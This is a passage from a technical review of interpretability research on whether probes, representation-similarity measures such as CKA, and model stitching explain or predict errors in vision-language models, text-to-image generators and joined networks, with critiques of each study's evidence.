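These figures imply that the probe still found evidence in about 31% of LLaVA's errors and 23% of Qwen's after the noise. The bounds therefore rest on the assumption that the probe wrongly finds evidence in no more than 31% and 23%, respectively, of the cases where it is truly missing. If the real rate were 50% for both models, the lower bound would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors are utilisation failures is fairly safe for LLaVA, but for Qwen it depends more on this assumption.

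The rate could be higher, because a visual token from a banana may rank "yellow" highly just because the words go together, even if the model hasn't encoded this banana's colour. Noise hides the colour but also makes the banana harder to recognise, which removes that cue, so the noisy images would make the probe look more reliable than it is. Objects in unusual colours, such as green bananas, would be a good test.

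Some of these utilisation failures may also be reasonable answers that the labels count as wrong. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's detailed descriptions into their short lists of options, so "beige" became "white" and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong, while the probe was trained on the merged labels. The probe also gets the object's outline from a human annotator, but the model has to find the object itself.

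### Testing the diagnosis by adding attention

Making a model attend more to an object's visual tokens should correct some answers about its colour if the tokens contain the colour and the model isn't using them enough, but it can't supply a colour the tokens don't contain. Veikherman and colleagues therefore raised the attention from every token in the question to the tokens inside the object's outline, at every layer. They added 2 to each of these attention scores before the model converted the scores to shares. This multiplies the weight of the object's tokens by about 7.4 relative to the others, so a 10% share of attention becomes 45%.

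This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those where it had not. It also made nearly 5% of the correct answers wrong.

The difference supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it. When the evidence is detectable, the model may already be closer to the right answer, so any disturbance would be more likely to correct the error. Adding the same amount of attention to a different part of the image would show whether the object's tokens matter. The 12% also suggests that the probe missed some evidence or that the extra attention sometimes produced a right answer by luck. Three-quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained wrong, so too little attention to the object is at most part of the problem.

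### Images that change without changing the answer

Another way to test whether a model uses visual evidence is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

sensitivity = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability with the original image, q is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all tokens. He counts a question as insensitive if its sensitivity is below 0.05, and between 40% and 97% of questions met that criterion across six models and three benchmarks. With natural logarithms, if the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" takes up the rest, the sensitivity is 0.037, so the question still counts as insensitive.

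To test whether the encoders represented the blur, he took 83 images to which one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was insensitive. He trained linear probes on each model's own encoder to distinguish the blurred images from the originals. The probes were 72% to 79% accurate, while the models' most probable answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The gap between these figures was at least 65 percentage points for every model, and he concludes that information about the change reaches the encoder but not the output.

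The gap is hard to interpret because the probe's accuracy and the rate of changed answers measure different things. Guessing would give the probe 50% accuracy, so even a useless probe would produce a large gap. The probe also detects blurring, not the answer to the question. If a blurred dog still looks like a dog, a model that keeps answering "yes" to "Is there a dog?" is using the image correctly. The 83 images were chosen for having little effect on Qwen3-VL's output, so that model's low rate of changed answers was almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that encoders can detect a change that doesn't affect the answer, but not that the models failed to use evidence they needed.

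### Calibrated outputs and grey images

A gap in accuracy between a probe and a model's answers can also come from the way the model chooses among the options. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of about 0.4 on every question. If it gives A 0.40 and C 0.35 on one question, it will answer A, even though 0.35 is unusually high for C. A small classifier trained on the model's output probabilities for other questions could correct this without using hidden states. If the corrected answers are as accurate as the probe, the gap is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

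In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) applied this check to questions about pairs of images. The first image has one marked point or shape, and the model must choose its match from four candidates in the second. The vision encoder processes the images separately, so only the language model can compare them.

Earlier work on this kind of task found that Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29.0% of questions correctly, while a probe reached 74.2%. But that probe was given the exact locations of the shapes, which the model has to find. Zhaoning Zhang therefore also trained a probe on the last token before the answer, where it can use only the information the model has gathered at that token. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B on three versions of the task, where guessing would give 25%.

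| Task | Model's answer | Calibrated output | Probe at the answer position | Comparison at the marked locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41% | 43% | 64% | 100% |
| The same point in two views of a scene | 77% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| The same part of two different objects | 44% | 46% | 43% | 60% |

The 100% on squiggles is uninformative because the matching shapes have identical pixels, so their vectors already match at the encoder's output, before the language model processes them. The gap of 21 percentage points between the probe at the answer position and the calibrated output is more meaningful. The gap was almost as large, at 19 points, for shapes with familiar names, so the lack of a word for a squiggle doesn't explain it. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, calibration removed the gap on familiar shapes (−0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −5.0 to 4.4) and left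 a gap of only 6 points on squiggles.

The model seems to fail at two stages. With exact copies, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, but the output doesn't depend on it, since strengthening or removing the signal that the probe reads there changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. With parts of different objects, such as the same ear on two dogs, the visual tokens contain information about the match that never reaches the answer position.

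A probe can also succeed without using the picture. Zhaoning Zhang tested this by replacing both images with plain grey, and the probe at the answer position then scored no more than 31.5%, close to chance. The comparison at the marked locations relied less on the rest of the image, since its accuracy usually fell by only 6 to 16 points when everything except the drawn markers was grey. For InternVL3.5-8B on views of the same scene, it fell only from 80.4% to 78.0%.

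The markers' appearance doesn't show which ones match, so the comparison probably used their positions. A point near the top left of one view is often near the top left of the other. The last column of the table therefore comes from images without drawn markers. These scores could also be somewhat too high, because the hidden states may still encode where each patch is. Running the same comparison on fully grey images would show by how much.

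Training provides better evidence that the visual tokens contain usable information about matching parts. Zhaoning Zhang trained only 32 of the language model's attention heads and left the encoder and projector unchanged. Training on 2,000 questions raised accuracy on matching parts from 43.0% to 71.2%, and the model also improved on two other benchmarks. The language model could hardly have learned this if the visual tokens lacked the information.

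The 32 heads contributed most to comparing the images, but the choice of heads mattered less than the headline gain suggests. Training random heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 67.7%, and a similarly small adjustment spread over all layers raised it to 79.2%. The experiment is stronger evidence of a utilisation failure than of where that failure occurs.

### Explaining past errors and predicting new ones

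Most of these methods explain errors that someone has already found. Veikherman and colleagues' probe checks for evidence of the right answer, so it can't run without that answer. It also needs the object's outline.

The paper's main finding implies that missing evidence would predict errors poorly. Flagging every question where the probe found no evidence would catch only 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's. Even if the probe found evidence behind every correct answer, this flag would have an AUROC of 0.58 for LLaVA and 0.65 for Qwen. Checking whether the model encoded the evidence becomes less useful for predicting errors as more of them are utilisation failures, in which the model encodes the evidence but still answers incorrectly.

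A more promising approach would be to score every colour on the list with the probe and flag the answer when a different colour scores highest, using the four-outcome comparison described for language models. An object detector could supply the outline. Veikherman and colleagues don't report such a test.

Probes can identify in advance whole classes of question that a model is likely to get wrong. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that the last layer's output passes through only one linear step before it becomes scores for the next token, so information that isn't linearly encoded there can't affect that token. If a well-trained probe at this point does no better than chance on blinkers at 50 metres, the model's immediate answers to such questions are unlikely to be better. A successful probe doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the model may still fail to use the information.

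Genpei Zhang's sensitivity score is the only measure here used to predict individual errors without knowing the right answer, and it requires a second run of the model on a blurred image. On the three main benchmarks, its AUROC for errors was typically between 0.45 and 0.60, which is close to chance. It reached 0.85 on maths questions and 0.87 on science questions for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but these were the best of 36 combinations of model and subject, and they came from only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on maths, it was 0.29, so low sensitivity was associated with correct answers. Combining the score with other signals sometimes helped, but in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and main benchmark, the best predictor was the probability the model assigned to its most likely token.

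## Whether differences between two representations predict failures when they are joined

Probing both sides of an interface requires a list of concepts and labels for each one, and it can miss concepts that nobody thought to test. A direct measure of how two representations differ would not need such a list. If researchers could calculate it before joining two models, they might be able to predict where the combined system will fail. They can measure the difference by comparing the geometry of the hidden states, or by connecting the two models and testing the result.

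### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used geometric measure. To calculate it, you give the same inputs to two networks and put their hidden states in two tables, A and B, with one row per input. The tables can have different numbers of columns. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two networks arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale. It is 0 if every coordinate of one is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the other.

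Here are invented hidden states from three networks for four pictures:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red | (3, 1) | 3 | (1, 3) |
| Large, green | (3, −1) | 3 | (1, −3) |
| Small, red | (−3, 1) | −3 | (−1, 3) |
| Small, green | (−3, −1) | −3 | (−1, −3) |

For A and B, BᵀA is (36, 0), AᵀA has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, and BᵀB is 36. So CKA is 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36), or about 0.99. Yet B has lost the colour completely, so a model that has to name the colour from B's states will be right half the time.

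For A and C, CKA is only 288/1312, or 0.22, even though C contains the same information as A. Tripling C's first coordinate and dividing its second by three turns it into A, so a simple join would work perfectly. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most, while the next model may depend on a direction in which they hardly vary.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Balogh and Jelasity removed progressively more low-variance directions from a layer's hidden states in image classifiers, and checked whether the change in CKA tracked the change in a linear probe's accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on the network and dataset. So CKA usually reflects the loss of usable information, but not reliably enough to show that a particular join will work.

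### Stitching

Stitching directly tests the join between two representations. Researchers freeze the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), then train a small map T between them, usually a linear map plus a constant shift. The projector in a vision-language model does a similar job, although developers often train the language model along with it.

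There are two common ways to train T. Task loss matching adjusts T until the joined network gives as many right answers as possible. Direct matching ignores the answers and makes T's output as close as possible to the hidden state that the receiver would have had for the same input:

minimise the average of ‖T(h_sender) − h_receiver‖

In both cases, the usual score is the joined network's accuracy divided by the receiver's original accuracy.

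This score measures how well the join works, so it can't count as a prediction of that. It could still be useful if success on one set of inputs implied success on others, but Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that such success often doesn't carry over when researchers train the stitch on the task.

They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks of each type differed only in their random starting weights. A sensible measure should score a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in its network, and should match it to the corresponding layer in another network of the same type. The table shows how often each measure did so.

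| Measure | ResNet-18, itself / twin's layer | Vision transformer, itself / twin's layer |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% / 96% | 100% / 35% |
| Stitch by direct matching | 100% / 66% | 100% / 12% |
| Stitch by task loss | 64% / 35% | 24% / 10% |
| Guessing | 12.5% / 12.5% | 8.3% / 8.3% |

The 24% makes the result look worse than it is, because many stitches had nearly the same accuracy as the original network and tiny differences could decide which layer ranked first. The bigger problem is that stitches between very distant layers scored so well, since early and late layers perform different functions.

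Balogh and Jelasity explain this by the states that T produces, which can make the receiver give the right class even when they are unlike its normal states. For each layer, they trained a detector to recognise hidden states unlike the layer's normal ones. In most cases, it could separate the stitched states from the normal ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1, even though the joined network classified images well. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, where T could have left the state unchanged.

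With direct matching, the joined network performed well only when the stitched states looked normal. Balogh and Jelasity still accept failure under task loss matching as evidence that two representations are incompatible, because the stitch fails even though it was trained for the task.

### A stitch that relies on one pixel

A joined network can also succeed because the sender uses a cue that the receiver would not use. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. Every cat image, for example, had a pixel of the same colour. The sender classified ordinary images barely better than chance. They stitched it to a receiver trained on ordinary images, using images that contained the pixel.

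In the deeper layers, every standard way of training the stitch made the two networks look very similar. The similarity score was accurate for images with the pixel, but it was not a reliable sign that the joined network would work on images without it.

Their remedy changes the images used to train the stitch. They start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's hidden state almost matches its state for a real photograph:

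‖h_sender(x′) − h_sender(x)‖ / ‖h_sender(x)‖ ≤ ρ

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the adjusted noise, and ρ is a small tolerance. The sender responds to the two almost identically, but the receiver may respond to them very differently. The stitch is then trained to reproduce the receiver's own responses to x′ and tested on normal test images. If the sender's response depends only on the pixel, x′ presumably needs little more than the right pixel, and the receiver's response to it will be unrelated to cats.

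With this method, agreement between the joined network and the receiver quickly fell to chance when the sender was pixel-trained, but fell much less when the sender was a twin of the receiver. The method also greatly reduced a related problem, in which the stitch learned to use pixel patterns that were absent from both networks' training data.

Training on the correct classes instead of the receiver's responses brought no such improvement, because the training then doesn't use the receiver's response to x′. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive measure of similarity to check theirs against, and that they tested only image classifiers. Their scores are also averages over many images. A low score is a good reason to look for a shortcut, but the experiments don't show whether it predicts which images the joined network will get wrong.

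### Usable information and its direction

Ordinary mutual information ignores how hard information is to extract, which makes it a poor guide to whether a join will work. Usable information counts only what a given family of predictors, V, can extract. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss with which any predictor in V can predict the label Y from the representation Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without Z. Then

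I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

If V contains only linear predictors, this is close to what a linear probe measures.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, connect this idea to stitching. Let Z₁ be the sender's hidden state and Z₂ the state the receiver would normally have. The family V contains the receiver's remaining layers, either by themselves or after one of the permitted stitches. They prove that

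I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, loss of the best stitched network − loss of the receiver by itself)

The left-hand side is the usable conditional information, which is what the receiver can learn about the label from its own states but not from the sender's. If the receiver has a loss of 0.6 and the best stitched network has a loss of 0.9, the sender's states lack 0.3 of this information.

The measure has a direction because one representation can contain everything the other needs without the reverse being true. Suppose network B from the earlier example sends its states to a receiver built for A. With A's own states, the receiver predicts the colour almost perfectly, and its loss is close to zero. B's states contain no colour information, so even the best stitch leaves the receiver giving red and green equal probability, and the loss rises to log 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit). A stitch from A to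 B loses nothing B needs, because it only has to drop the colour. CKA is 0.99 in both directions because its formula is symmetric.

Consecutive layers of a single network behave similarly. The later layer computes its state from the earlier one, so a good enough forward stitch always exists, but if the later layer discards information, no backward stitch can recover it.

Almudévar and Ortega recommend checking both directions before calling two representations similar, and they use the lower of the two scores. When one model feeds another, only the direction from sender to receiver matters, so using the lower score could make you reject a join that would work well.

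The result also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They found that stitched networks almost always kept at least as much of their accuracy on the groups as on the classes. A join that passes a test on broad categories may therefore fail on finer ones.

One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, it measured how much of the variance in one layer's states a simple map from the other layer could reconstruct (R²), and compared this with the accuracy of the network formed by stitching the two layers together. As R² approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy also approached 1. But stitches often worked even when R² was low, because the task didn't need the details that the map failed to reconstruct.

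This is the best evidence here that a difference measured in advance can predict whether a join works. A nearly perfect reconstruction suggests that the join will work, but we can infer little from a poor one. The reconstruction does have to be nearly perfect, because in the earlier example B explains 90% of the variance in A and still lacks the colour.

CKA and reconstruction by rotation and scaling measured nearly the same thing in fully connected networks, where the two scores shared 93.7% of their variance. Almudévar and Ortega made this comparison only for that type of network. They did not test transformers, and they stitched only networks of the same general type. Each of their data points is a pair of layers rather than an image, so the results can't show which inputs a joined network will fail on.

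### Text encoders that feed image generators

Image generators, for example, join a text encoder to a diffusion model. The encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the diffusion model uses to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Two common encoders are CLIP, which was trained to match captions with images, and T5, which was trained on text alone. Generators often draw the right objects in the wrong colours, such as a yellow book for the prompt "a red book and a yellow vase". Researchers call this a failure of attribute binding.

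*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for looking inside the encoder. The method takes the hidden states from an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and uses the diffusion model to generate an image from the result. The paper applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and Deep Floyd, which has a T5 encoder.

In Deep Floyd, a single object typically appeared correctly between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers often produced the right items in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", one such layer produced a cake decorated with a cloud.

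The two encoders also differed in which of two nouns appeared first. With T5, it was more often the noun on which the other depended grammatically, wherever it stood in the sentence, while with CLIP it was usually the noun that came first in the prompt. This fits with T5 representing more of the sentence's structure, though each group had only 40 prompts.

Toker and colleagues' main analysis covers prompts that the full system drew correctly, so it describes how successful pictures develop rather than what predicts failure. The diffusion model was not trained on intermediate states, so a muddled picture could mean that the layer hasn't yet computed the relation, or only that the diffusion model can't use the layer's encoding of it.

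Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, looked for the cause of binding failures in CLIP. For a prompt such as "a green bench and a red car", they measured how much "green" and "red" each contributed to the vector for "car" in the attention step. They counted the layers where the wrong colour or texture contributed more, over 780 prompts about colours and 582 about textures. CLIP had many more of these layers than T5. T5's count also included cases where "bench" drew more on "red", so the counting method doesn't explain its lower count.

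They then tested whether the diffusion model could draw these scenes with better input. They kept Stable Diffusion 1.4 frozen and, for each prompt, adjusted the text vectors until they suited a set of good pictures of the scene. A separate vision-language model scored the results:

| Type of prompt | CLIP's own vectors | Adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Texture | 0.43 | 0.73 |
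| Shape | 0.36 | 0.59 |

So the diffusion model can produce much better pictures, and much of the problem is in its input. But this doesn't mean that CLIP lost the information. The vectors were adjusted using correct pictures of the same scene as a guide, much as a stitch is trained on a task, and they may be unlike anything CLIP produces.

Another of their experiments suggests that CLIP's output often does contain the right pairing. They trained a single linear map that combines each token's vector with those of its neighbours, and used it for all prompts. This improved the colour score by about 16% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A fixed map doesn't encode which object in a given prompt should be red, so it must have relied on information already in CLIP's vectors, perhaps simply that "red" stood next to "book".

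Newer generators use both CLIP and T5, and binding failures persist. Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, conclude that the information isn't missing but is in a form that the diffusion model never learned to connect with images. They calculate a difference between the two encoders' vectors for each prompt:

Δ = W z_T5 − z_CLIP

where W is a learned matrix that converts T5's vector to CLIP's format. During training, Δ selects which part of the diffusion model's hidden state has to match features from a separate vision model. The largest gains were on attribute binding, spatial relations and scenes with several objects. One of their models did better after 200,000 training steps than the best competing method after 400,000.

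Hemmat and colleagues describe Δ as the part of T5's representation that CLIP's can't express linearly. That is too strong, because they train W to help the diffusion model, not to predict CLIP's vector as well as possible, so some of Δ may be information the two encoders share. They use Δ to improve training and don't test whether prompts with a larger Δ fail more often.

### Predicting failures from angles inside one model

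*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts individual failures from how differently a single model represents two concepts. A model may be able to name the author of *1984* and give George Orwell's birth year, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues suspect that this happens when the model represents the two parts of the question in similar directions, which makes them interfere with each other.

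They measure this as

interference = the largest value, over concepts i, of (1/n) Σ |cos(a_i, a_j)|

where a_i is the vector for concept i, n is the number of vectors, and the sum runs over all the others. With two vectors, this is half the absolute cosine between them, so it ranges from 0 for vectors at right angles to 0.5 for parallel ones.

They tested the idea in three settings. In the first, they trained small transformers from scratch on artificial commands such as "jump twice". In the second, existing language models answered two-step questions, and the vectors came from the last token of each single-step question. In the third, models recalled facts in ten languages. One vector came from the English version of the question, and a set of others represented the target language. For the language models, they kept only questions whose parts the model could answer separately.

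The table shows the correlation between interference and whether the answer is correct. It also shows the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over thresholds. A random ranking gets a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate.

| Setting | Correlation | PR-AUC | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, the small model with the strongest correlation | −0.28 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
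| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.21 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo 7B | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.29 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.09 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The effect is consistent but small. On two further models, interference was a better predictor than the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. But a correlation of −0.21 means interference accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.855 for two-step questions, but they calculated it from average accuracy in groups of questions with similar interference, and averaging removes most of the variation that makes individual failures hard to predict.

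The result for two-step questions also depends on a preparatory step. Hidden states cluster by things like the type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, Llama's correlation changed sign, to +0.18, and the PR-AUC fell just below the failure rate. Within each pair of clusters, higher interference did go with more failures, and they reasonably argue that differences between the clusters hid this when they pooled the questions. However, they identified Llama's clusters by looking at plots, and anyone repeating the study should choose the clusters before seeing the answers.

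For the language models, the only baseline was a random ranking. The two-step questions came from 26 datasets of varying difficulty, including questions asking whether a sum is odd or even. A predictor given only a question's dataset might do as well. The question's wording, or the model's confidence on the separate parts, would also be worth testing as baselines.

The experiments with commands had better controls. In 11 of 13 settings, interference predicted failures better than how often concepts occurred, or occurred together, in the training data. Lu and colleagues also trained models on identical data with different random starts, and kept the 75 that made enough errors to study. On average, a model's own angles predicted its failures better than about 55% of the other models' angles did, where 50% would mean no advantage. As with Ashuach and colleagues' error probes, most of the signal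 was common to all the models.

Lu and colleagues' method doesn't require running the model on the combined question, but to get the second vector for the *1984* question, you have to know that George Orwell wrote the book.

The method also can't be applied directly to two separately trained models, because their coordinates don't correspond. You would need a map between them before you could measure any angle.

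### What a predictive test needs

To show that a difference between two models predicts failures when they are joined, a study would have to meet three conditions:

- The researchers measure the difference before they run the joined system on the test questions.
- They score failures question by question, because an average can't show which questions will fail.
- They compare the prediction with a baseline that includes each model's own errors.

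The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the sender and receiver each fail independently on 10% of questions, and the joined system fails whenever either does. Even with a perfect join, the system will fail on 19% of questions. If it actually fails on 30%, the join accounts for only 11 percentage points. A predictor based only on which questions each model fails by itself would have an AUROC of 0.82. A difference score with an AUROC of 0.80 could therefore contain no information about the join. Researchers would have to measure how much adding the score improves that predictor, or test the score only on the 81% of questions that both models can handle alone.

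None of the studies discussed here meets all three conditions for two separately trained models. Almudévar and Ortega measure a difference without running the joined model, but they score each pair of layers as a whole rather than individual questions. Lu and colleagues predict failures on individual questions and exclude those where a separate part fails, but they study parts of one model. Even a good difference score would miss utilisation failures, in which the needed information crosses the interface but the receiving model doesn't use it.

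CLIP and Deep Floyd would suit a first test, because Deep Floyd's diffusion model was trained on T5's vectors, not CLIP's. Researchers could fit a map from CLIP's vectors to T5's by direct matching on one set of prompts, allowing for the different ways the two encoders divide text into tokens. On new prompts such as "a red book and a yellow vase", the difference score would be the map's reconstruction error, which they could calculate without generating any images.

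A probe on CLIP's vectors would show whether the pairing of colours and objects can be decoded from them, and running Deep Floyd with its own T5 encoder would show which prompts it fails even without CLIP. The researchers would then connect CLIP to Deep Floyd through the map, generate several pictures for each prompt, and check whether the reconstruction error improves predictions of which prompts fail. They should also record each prompt's length and number of objects, since longer prompts and prompts with more objects are probably harder to reconstruct and to draw.
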